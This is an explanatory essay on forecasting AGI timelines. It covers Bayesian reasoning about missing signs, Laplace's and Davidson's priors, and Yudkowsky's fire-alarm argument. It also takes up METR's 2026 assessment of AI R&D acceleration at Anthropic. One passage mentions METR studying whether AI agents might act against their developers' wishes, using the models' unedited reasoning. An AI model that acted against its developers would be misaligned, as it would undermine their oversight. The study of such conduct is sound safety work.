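A missing sign can raise the forecast if the sign is less likely to appear when the milestone is close. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of publishing routine research results in any quarter if it has nothing to protect, and a 60% chance if it is close to the milestone. If we start with a 20% estimate that it is close, a quarter without results would raise the estimate to 50%, but a quarter with results must lower it, to 14%. Anyone who treats a company's silence as a sign that it is close should be able to say when they last became less worried because the company published something.

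### When the only news is that time has passed

A forecast also changes when a year passes and the only news is that the milestone did not arrive. In August, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance of arriving by January 2030. If it doesn't arrive by June 2027 and Lifland learns nothing else, the chance that it arrives by January 2030 falls from 50% to 40 out of the remaining 90, or 44%. The median date therefore moves later, even though nothing has gone wrong with the forecast.

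But a forecast doesn't always change as time passes. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start, after 50 rolls without a 1, and just before the roll that ends the game. (The 1 comes up within 14 rolls more often than not, but a few very long waits raise the average.) The person rolling knows that this forecast will eventually be badly wrong, but can't improve it.

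The old joke that AGI is always 20 years away would be a good forecast if AGI had a known and constant 1 in 20 chance of arriving each year.

#### The rule of succession

Nobody knows the chance that transformative AI will arrive in a given year, or whether that chance is fixed, like a die's. Each year without it is evidence that the chance is low. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a way to update the estimate, assuming that every possible chance per trial, from 0 to 100%, is equally plausible at the start. After *n* trials without success, the rule gives the next trial a chance of 1/(*n* + 2), as though one success and one failure had already been counted before the first trial. The chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

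AI research began as a field at a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. Seventy years without AGI therefore give a 10/81, or about 12%, chance of AGI in the next ten years.

The rule would have been far too optimistic when AI research began. At the time of the Dartmouth workshop, it would have given a 50% probability of AGI within a year and 91% within ten years. With monthly instead of yearly trials, the ten-year figure would have been 99%. The length of a trial hardly matters now, since monthly trials also give about 12% for the next decade, but the rule may still be too optimistic.

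#### Semi-informative priors

Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), fixes the rule by adding some common sense about how long ambitious research takes. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. The calculation requires choosing the year attempts to build AGI began, what counts as one attempt, the chance that the first attempt would succeed, and how quickly failures should lower the estimate.

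The chance of success on the first attempt matters most, and Davidson estimated it by comparing AGI with other projects. Eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields eventually reached took a median of 75 years. Few technologies have changed work and society as much as AGI might, which suggests a yearly chance below about 1 in 130. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year before AI began to solve them. Davidson considers all of these comparisons fairly weak, but uses them to set a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 for the first year, with a best guess of 1 in 300.

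(Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an otherwise helpful explanation with diagrams, gives the best guess for the first attempt as 4%. That is Davidson's result for AGI by 2036. A 4% chance in the first year would have meant even odds of AGI by 1980.)

If the chance of AGI in the first year was 1/*F*, and we use Davidson's usual setting for how quickly failures lower the chance, the formula becomes *m*/(*F* + *n* + *m* − 1). With *F* = 300, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%. In 1956 the chance for the following ten years would have been 3.2%, so seventy years of failure have lowered it by about 0.6 percentage points.

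A person who initially thought AGI would probably take centuries should not be surprised that more than 70 years of trying haven't produced it. Davidson concludes that "we've been trying for ages" can't by itself justify a very low probability of AGI soon. Anyone who gives such a low probability is relying mainly on how hard they would have expected AGI to be before anyone tried. Past failure is a better argument against high confidence that AGI is close, because people who hold that view usually have to explain why it isn't here already.

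The starting year matters a lot for Laplace's rule but much less for Davidson's version. Davidson considers starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable. Another candidate is 1650, when philosophers began trying to turn reasoning into a system of symbols. The table gives the chance of AGI in the ten years from the end of 2026.

| Attempts began in | Rule of succession | First-year chance of 1 in 300 |
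|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 27% | 3.0% |
| 1956 | 12% | 2.6% |
| 1650 | 2.6% | 1.5% |

The count could even start in 5000 BC, since people have always tried to reduce their work. Very little technology appeared in most of the years since then, though. When Davidson weights each year by its share of technological or economic progress, or by the world's population, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 count as only about 140 to 220 modern years.

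The forecast depends more on what counts as an attempt. Counting calendar years treats 1957, when a handful of people worked on AI, the same as 2026. Davidson also tries counting each 1% increase in the total years researchers have worked on AI, or each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Both were growing fast in 2021, so the following 15 years would contain many more attempts than an average 15 years. The central estimate for AGI by 2036 is 4% with calendar years, 8% with researchers' work and 15% with computing power.

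Davidson's estimate was 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. It combines the three ways of counting, then shifts weight away from any version that should have led people to expect AGI by now. The same method works on forecasters. Suppose a person trusts Kokotajlo and Lifland equally, and the Automated Coder has not arrived by November 2027. Kokotajlo gave that outcome a 50% chance. If Lifland gave it 85%, the person should now give Lifland's forecast 63% of the weight and Kokotajlo's 37%.

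Davidson's calculation doesn't need an identifiable "first trial." It can start from the chance of success in the first 50 or 100 years of research, about which a person can have a sensible opinion, and it then makes no difference how one divides up the time. A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the whole approach useless, arguing that there was never a clear-cut first trial and that it makes no sense to give one a probability. The reader is right that nobody can point to the first trial, but this doesn't undermine the calculation. The more serious weakness is that Davidson's plausible range for the chance of success in the first year spans a factor of ten, and when that chance is low, the answer is almost proportional to it.

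By design, the calculation also leaves out everything people have learned about what AI can do. Davidson worked out that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. That is a starting point for someone who has spent 70 years in isolation and knows only how much went into AI research and that AGI had not arrived. Raising the estimate from 4.6% to 50% takes evidence that is 21 times as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't. Three independent signs, each 2.75 times as likely if AGI is near, would be enough. If the three have a common cause, they may count as only one sign, which would raise the estimate to just 12%. AI's recent record would make 4.6% hard to defend, but how far to move depends heavily on how many separate pieces of evidence one thinks that record contains.

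### If more effort raises the chance

A failure leaves the chance of success on the next attempt unchanged with the die, but lowers it under Laplace's and Davidson's rules. In some searches, each failure makes the next attempt more likely to succeed.

Suppose someone is 80% sure that their keys are in one of the ten drawers of a desk, but has no idea which. Each drawer has an 8% chance of holding the keys. After the person finds the first five drawers empty, the chance that the keys are in the desk at all has fallen to 67%, but the chance that they are in the sixth drawer has risen to about 13%, because there are fewer places left.

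Davidson applies this kind of reasoning to computing power. He assumes that developing AGI takes at least as much computation as running a human brain for two weeks, about 10^21 operations, and that AGI will very probably arrive by the time developers use as much as all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10^41. If we set aside a 20% chance that even the larger amount isn't enough, the remaining 80% is spread evenly over the 20 tenfold steps between the two, so each step gets 4%. After ten steps without success, the chance of success at the next step rises to 6.7%.

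The forecast then depends on how fast developers go through the steps. Between 1956 and 2020 the price of computing fell by a factor of about 100 billion, or roughly tenfold every six years. When companies also multiply their spending, they can go through several steps in the time that one used to take. This way of reasoning gave a 15% chance of AGI by 2036 if spending on the largest training run reached $100 million, a level companies have long since passed, and 29% if it reached $100 billion.

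On this view, the decades of failure before 2010 are weak evidence about the 2020s, because researchers then were opening only one drawer every few years. The view also implies that the yearly chance would fall sharply if spending stopped growing, which neither the die nor a count of calendar years would show.

The argument assumes that a shortage of computing power was holding AI research back. If AGI also needs several deep new ideas, and these arrive at about the same rate as before, then rapidly adding computing power won't bring it much closer. AI kept improving as companies spent more, which is evidence against this possibility, but the evidence is stronger for programming than for abilities that have improved less.

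### A list of signs from 2021

In 2021 a member of an internet forum asked others to imagine that it was 2031 and AGI had arrived. They were to explain why it had been obvious all along that AGI was close, using signs already visible in 2021 and signs that would appear in the following years. This is a good way to list signs in advance, and some of the answers are now old enough to check.

The most detailed answer was a story written as if in July 2031, in which neural networks reached the size of a human brain in 2022, the first AGI arrived in 2023 and large effects on the world began in 2025. Another participant correctly objected that training the story's network would take about a million times as much computation as training GPT-3, more than anyone could pay for by 2023. In early 2023 a commenter called the story "arguably too conservative", because ChatGPT was doing well on intelligence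 tests earlier than the commenter had expected. AGI did not arrive that year, even though this early sign had seemed to confirm the whole story.

A different answer listed three signs: a new algorithm would match the best results on a well-studied problem with a hundredth or a thousandth of the computation, experts would see at once how to apply it elsewhere, and major institutions would race to scale it up. An enormous race to scale up AI did happen, but it began without such an algorithm. Companies mostly scaled up descendants of the language models that people on the forum were already discussing. The prediction in a third answer was that AI would translate neural networks into exact, readable algorithms, which nobody can yet do for a whole large model.

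These misses are weaker evidence than they look. A story with many specific details is unlikely to come true in full even if AGI arrives by 2031, so its failure rules out one route but is little evidence against the others. The July 2031 account gave AGI a "fairly high chance" within ten years, and that deadline hasn't passed.

Another problem with the exercise is that everyone described a world in which AGI was near, while the calculation also needs descriptions of one in which it wasn't. A race to build bigger models would have been quite likely in both, since chatbots can make money without leading to AGI. Forecasters can fix this by writing a second account, set in a 2031 in which AGI still seems far off, and keeping only the signs that differ between the two. A second account written in 2021 might well have included excellent chatbots, but it probably wouldn't have included AI solving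 a Millennium Prize problem. AI did that in September 2026, when it solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

A later discussion of much the same question, after METR published its time-horizon chart, produced a more useful list. One participant thought that if AGI were near, self-driving cars might be more common, Anthropic's Claude would be better at the video game Pokémon, and language models would have had a few new insights in fields that suited them. The participant wasn't convinced that the models had produced such insights, and counted this against AGI being near. That was a fair use of a missing sign. But AI has since made undisputedly new discoveries in mathematics, and anyone who lowered their estimate because such discoveries were missing now has to raise it.

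## Whether past breakthroughs gave warning

Listing signs in advance helps only if people act when the signs appear. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argued that no sign of AGI will be clear enough to make people act. His essay on fire alarms relies on a psychology experiment and on stories about inventors who failed to foresee their own inventions.

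### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm works by making it socially safe to react. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. He rejects the usual view that it works by alerting people to a fire, because false alarms are so common that smoke coming from under a door is stronger evidence of one.

Yudkowsky argued that there would be signs of AGI but no clear alarm, because people can explain away any single result. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess was easier for computers than they had thought. Prominent researchers had said they would believe AGI was near if they could see how to build it with current tools, no longer found their own work difficult, or were impressed by how smart an AI seemed. Yudkowsky expected none of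 these to happen until it was too late. He concluded that people should start working on safety while still uncertain, because anyone waiting for an alarm would wait too long.

He suggested that people who say they are too uncertain to act imagine that everyone on Earth gives AGI the same probability as they do and agrees on what to do about it. If acting would then feel easy, something other than uncertainty is stopping them.

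Yudkowsky also doubted that confident forecasts of a late arrival for AGI were based on any real model of progress. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked the panellists to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one suggested unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything. Another said AI would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences where working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense. That prediction only just held, since AI passed 90% in 2019.

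Yudkowsky's essay was wrong on at least one point. It treated an AI that seems smart in conversation as much the same thing as an AGI, but ChatGPT seemed smart to many people in 2022 and AGI did not arrive with it. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* reports that some people consider ChatGPT a partial alarm, because the public began paying attention to AI and work on safety increased. But the same page also supports the essay's main claim. It notes that AI has passed the thresholds people once proposed as alarms, and that few took this to mean AGI was imminent.

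### Smoke, alarms and other people

Latane and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students fill in a questionnaire while white smoke came into the room through a vent. Seventy-five percent of the students who were alone reported it. When two actors sat with the student and ignored the smoke, only one of ten students did. In groups of three real participants, someone reported the smoke in three of eight groups. If each participant had been as likely to report it as a student alone, someone would have done so in 98% of the groups.

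Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look frightened, so they stay calm while watching the others, who are also staying calm. But as Grace (2021) points out in "Beyond fire alarms", a long reply to Yudkowsky, the participants who stayed said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the others. Grace adds that the groups were right, since there was no fire.

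People are less likely to act when others are present, an effect that is well established at least for helping someone in trouble. *Bystander Effect* (Barleben and O'Mahony) describes a 1981 review in which people helped more often when alone in 48 of 56 comparisons. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that company reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker when people saw the situation as dangerous. In an experiment reported by The Psychologist, a small, skinny man appeared to turn violent towards a woman, and 50% of people who were alone went to help, against 6% of those with company. When the man was large, 44% of those alone and 40% of those with company helped.

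So the presence of other people matters most when the danger is unclear, as the danger from AI has been for most of the field's history. This supports Yudkowsky's worry about groups. But it doesn't show that an alarm would solve the problem, and a later experiment suggests an alarm might not.

Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, used a fire alarm instead of smoke. They tested 150 people, half in a real room and half in a virtual copy. Each participant was alone, with a person who ignored the alarm, or with a person who got up and left. The table shows the results for the real room, calculated from the paper's odds ratios, with 25 people in each condition.

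| | Alone | With someone who did nothing | With someone who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported smoke, 1968 | 75% | 10% | Not tested |
| Left after a fire alarm, 2016 | 68% | 12% | 92% |

The alarm was no more effective than the smoke at getting people to react. If alarms worked by making it safe to react, people beside a passive companion should have felt free to leave, but 22 out of 25 stayed. Seeing someone else leave had a much larger effect. The samples were small, and a fifth of the people in the real room thought the alarm was part of the experiment, but the result is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's account of how alarms work.

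*Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*, a review of research on fires, cites a study in which experts relied less on information from others than untrained people did. That is a reason to care about what AI researchers do when they are worried, since other people may take cues from them.

### Flight and the atomic bomb

Yudkowsky argues from history that big inventions often seem decades away until shortly before they arrive, even to their inventors. His examples are real, but they look different when we consider who could have known what, and when.

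**Powered flight.** In a 1908 speech, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901, after a disappointing season of glider tests, that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. In the winter after the 1901 tests, they had built a wind tunnel and found that the published lift figures they had been relying on were wrong. By the autumn of 1902 they had a glider they could control, and in March 1903 they applied for a patent. They therefore had good reason to expect success for about a year before it came.

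Anyone judging from the newspapers would have become less confident about powered flight just before the Wright brothers achieved it. The best-known American attempt was by Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, whose machine fell into the Potomac River in October 1903 and again nine days before the Wrights flew.

In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". He was right about the methods of the time, which used far more energy than they released. But within weeks of reading a report of the speech, Leo Szilard thought of a way it might work. In a chain reaction, an atom hit by one neutron might release two, which would hit two more atoms, and so on. Nobody knew which element would do this. The missing fact, which chemists in Berlin discovered only in December 1938, was that uranium atoms split when hit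 by neutrons.

Enrico Fermi expressed his doubts a few weeks later, in early 1939. Yudkowsky describes him as 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before building the first one. In Szilard's account, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. This was nearly four years before Fermi's reactor started up in December 1942. Nobody had yet measured whether splitting uranium released enough neutrons to sustain one, but by spring 1939 teams in New York and Paris had found that it released more than one for each atom split.

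Fermi's estimate of 10% wasn't a mistake just because a chain reaction turned out to be possible. He gave it before the decisive measurement, then helped make the measurement and changed his mind. (Yudkowsky also recalls Fermi saying in 1940 that nuclear power was fifty years off, but says he has lost the source.) Rabi's reply is more useful, because it shows that they could disagree about the odds and still agree that the experiment was urgent.

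**The secret bomb programme.** For about a year and a half, outsiders could follow research on splitting uranium in the journals, which published around a hundred papers on it in 1939 alone. Then American physicists agreed to stop publishing. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through the latest journals in a university library to see how colleagues abroad had responded to his own work on uranium. He found almost nothing on the subject, and the leading researchers' names no longer appeared. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build one too.

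Flyorov was right, and he did not treat silence alone as proof of secrecy. A busy field had gone quiet all at once, which was much more likely if governments had taken it over than if physicists had lost interest. War work on radar could have explained some of the silence, but probably not so complete a change. Still, he could learn from the journals only that a programme existed, not how close it was to a bomb, because the silence began about five years before Hiroshima and did not change as the work progressed. The Soviet government had better information, because its spies in Britain had been reporting on the bomb since 1941.

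In these cases, how much warning people had depended on how close they were to the work. The Wrights had about a year, and nuclear physicists had more than six years between the discovery of fission in Berlin and the bombing of Hiroshima. Most other people had none. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, while everyone else judges by what they know themselves. It fits less well with his suggestion that even insiders can't see a breakthrough coming, since both the Wrights and Fermi changed their minds well before they succeeded.

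### Technologies that looked close

Experts have also been too optimistic. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion power within twenty years. Three years later John Cockcroft, head of Britain's atomic research laboratory, said he was 90% certain that a machine called ZETA had achieved fusion. His team withdrew the claim within months. No laboratory experiment released more fusion energy than its lasers or heating equipment delivered until December 2022. Even in that experiment, the lasers drew about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the fusion released.

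Some predictions about AI have also been too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, and they couldn't. Elon Musk promised in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017. That didn't happen, but Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. People who had expected driverless cars everywhere by then were wrong about the date and the scale, but right that the technology could work.

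Neither kind of story can show how often experts are wrong when they say "not soon." Suppose a technology arrives fifty years after people first take it seriously, and every year an expert says that it won't arrive in the next five. The expert is right 45 times and wrong five times. Someone collecting bad predictions can quote one of the last five, and can do the same for any technology that eventually arrives. To find the error rate, one would have to list everything that experts called distant at a given date and count how many arrived quickly. Five surprises would be alarming on a list of ten but not on a list of five hundred, and a reader can't tell from the stories alone how long the list is.

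In these stories, experts often doubted a breakthrough even shortly before it happened, so expert doubt is weak evidence that AGI is far away. Expert confidence is also weak evidence that AGI is close, since experts in fusion and early AI were confident too soon.

#### Counting sudden jumps

AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, tried to count more carefully in a 2020 study of 38 technological trends. It looked for moments when a measure jumped by a hundred years' worth of progress at its earlier rate. It found ten events that clearly caused such a jump, and 53 that caused smaller or less certain ones. The ten include the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic in 1858, the George Washington Bridge in 1931, the first nuclear weapons in 1945 and a new kind of superconductor in 1987.

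The researchers chose trends that seemed especially likely to contain a jump, so jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole. Still, ten jumps are enough to show that a smooth trend can break upwards without any sign in its past values.

A jump in a measure isn't always a surprise, though. The George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the record span, but New Yorkers could watch it being built for four years. Companies had tried to lay the Atlantic cable in 1857, and newspapers followed every attempt. There was much less warning of the jump in superconductors. The record temperature had barely moved for over a decade when two physicists in Zurich beat it in 1986, and within a year others had nearly tripled their result.

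All of these will surprise people who watch only a chart, but watching what is being built gives warning of some of them. Training a large AI model is like building the bridge in that outsiders can see the construction, in this case of data centres. But they can't tell from the data centres how capable the model will be.

### The replies to Yudkowsky

Sarah Constantin, who was working on applications of AI, counted the lack of any sign of a secret AGI as weak evidence against one. She also objected to the idea that people *ought* to feel urgency. But she thought useful safety research was already possible, and later said she didn't really disagree about the fire alarm.

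Grace disagreed more deeply, arguing that even fires don't have fire alarms of the kind Yudkowsky describes. People often ignore real alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant who was with other people stayed put while an alarm rang. When a Woolworths store in Manchester caught fire in 1979, all ten people who died were in the restaurant, where some people had been unwilling to leave their meals. When people do leave, it is often because an authority tells them to, the noise is unbearable, or the alarm has woken them up.

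Grace thinks groups usually respond to danger by escalating gradually. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, someone else goes to look, and the group becomes more or less worried. Society has dealt with other risks this way. A few biologists worried about combining DNA from different species, and their concern led to a safety conference at Asilomar in 1975, despite opposition from colleagues until the end. A 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences supported the theory that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and several countries banned them. Grace doesn't know of a single event in either case that convinced everyone at once.

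But her list has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's, because it leaves out the risks that people noticed and neglected. Doctors warned about leaded petrol in 1925, and most countries went on selling it for another half century or more. Escalating concern can lead to action, but far too slowly. A reader of Grace's essay made the related point that if natural alarms hardly exist, that is bad news, because somebody then has to go to the expense of building one.

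Grace and Yudkowsky therefore give different advice. Yudkowsky argues that people should act now because no better moment will come. Grace thinks that someone whose best guess is to do nothing about AGI shouldn't start acting merely because there is no alarm. She thinks they should keep reading the evidence and correct for people's tendency to play down their fears around others. The experiments support this correction but don't show how large it should be.

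She also notes that people build fire alarms and decide how everyone should respond to them long before there is a fire. It is easier to write a cautious rule for a distant emergency than to be the first to act during one. People could do the same for AI by agreeing now on a measurement and on what will happen if it passes a certain level.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately pacing" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

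The letter came from people close to the work, so it is better evidence than a petition from the public, but it is weak evidence about dates. An employee could have signed it because they had seen AI speeding up research inside their company, or because they thought AGI was fifteen years away and wanted the tools ready in time.

It failed as a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, because people still disagreed about whether there was a fire, and those who thought there was one disagreed about what to do. On 14 September Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In October he announced a task force on AI led by the director of national intelligence, and in November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

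The letter looks more like the companion in Kinateder and Warren's experiment who got up and left. A programmer at an AI company who was worried in August could point to more than a thousand colleagues who had publicly said they were worried too, and the heads of the largest companies spoke up within two months. They may have had reasons of their own, so their statements can't be credited to the letter alone, but the sequence is what Grace's account predicts. It also fits Yudkowsky's fear that agreement will come too late. To decide between the two, we would need to know how much time is left, and the people best placed to judge are inside the companies.

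## What can be known about progress inside AI companies

Staff at an AI company usually work with a new model before the public can buy it, and some models never go on sale. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that a model may already be helping to build its successor while the public record ends with the previous generation. Anyone who follows AI through product launches is therefore always somewhat behind, by a margin the company controls.

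The unreleased models may be only slightly better than public ones. In *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) replotted scores for Anthropic's models and found that two unreleased ones differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points from public models of the same date. Scores were rising by about 29 points a year, so the difference equals about three weeks of progress.

How heavily the companies use their models probably matters more. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Companies also keep their training methods secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether an improvement will continue or was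 a trick that worked once.

Public data can hide an acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone would fit a single jump when the model Mythos appeared, with no change in the pace of progress before or after. The scores of unreleased models make a single jump much harder to believe.

Public data can also suggest that growth is accelerating when no single company is growing faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share of the total rises, even if neither company's own growth rate increases.

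### What companies disclose

| Disclosure | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| System card (a report issued with a new model) | How capable that model is | Staff may have been using the model for some time |
| Staff survey | Whether employees feel faster | People judge their own speed badly |
| Amount of code | How much programming AI has taken over | Research involves much more than code |
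| Risk report | The company's own estimate and reasoning | The private version may differ |
| Securities filing | What the company will tell investors | The wording is usually broad |
| Outside assessment | Whether internal data support the company's account | The company may control what the public sees |

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the staff survey behind it provided little evidence, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and badly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

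METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating a key field of research. METR was right to count this as evidence, because the model was on sale and some of its many users would probably have noticed if it could automate a field. A lack of such reports about an unreleased model would be very weak evidence.

AI companies have sometimes let outside evaluators test unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR used this access to study whether AI agents might act against their developers' wishes. Measuring how fast a company is improving its models requires different access, mainly to records covering a year or more.

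### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR got such access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team, equivalent to 2.5 full-time employees, spent 12 August to 29 October at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed staff surveys and data on computing power, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. According to Brinsa, they did not ask to try those models themselves. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its AI, mostly for analysing data.

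The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement of Anthropic | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) |

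A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously would have in almost two. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that changing an assumption about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks can move the estimate to between 1.1 and 2.9, and that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. So the wider range is a better guide to the uncertainty in an estimate based on public scores.

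Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, in which case much of its apparent acceleration isn't real. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case the acceleration could be real. The lower figure is also a reason not to assume that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

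METR's overall judgement, which most but not all of the team shared, covers "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a gradable result. It compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and relies on evidence that Anthropic did not let METR publish.

#### How much of it is due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more ideas.

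METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the extra pace is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence for AI's share, and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. If the share were only half, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.45 times the old one.

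METR understood that AI could not yet make major contributions to the central parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it soon might.

#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the evidence removed. Anthropic's reason was that this information could help other developers speed up. METR controlled its own conclusions but acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

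Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, and METR had not yet reached a conclusion on it. One METR team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

The conclusion is more believable because METR did not start out expecting it. Mowshowitz was surprised that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and adds that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Still, readers can check only the benchmark part of METR's reasoning, which by itself is compatible with a fairly small acceleration.

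### The August risk report

The same access let METR compare what Anthropic had written publicly and privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, and it considered a figure above two plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private report.

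According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

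Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's safety policy counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" once it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The estimated speedup of 1.97 has an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3, which makes it indistinguishable from 2, so the estimate alone can't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

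### Why feeling faster is a poor measure

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff reported that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR gave the result little weight.

METR had good reason to be careful, because programmers in its own trial had misjudged how AI affected their speed. The trial ran from February to June 2025 with experienced programmers working on open-source software, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. Tasks took about 20% longer with AI, but the programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

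The trial shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. It doesn't show that today's much better AI slows anyone down, and some of the programmers had little experience with the tools. On average, the programmers overestimated their speed by a factor of nearly 1.5. An error of that size would turn a true eightfold speed-up into a reported twelvefold one, so it could not by itself account for the speed-ups reported in the Slack polls, although quick emoji votes may be much less accurate than answers in a trial.

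METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the results an unreliable signal, mainly because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. As AI gets more useful, fewer people agree to work without it, which makes the comparison harder. Their reluctance is some evidence that AI helps, but they may also want to keep a tool that only makes their work more pleasant.

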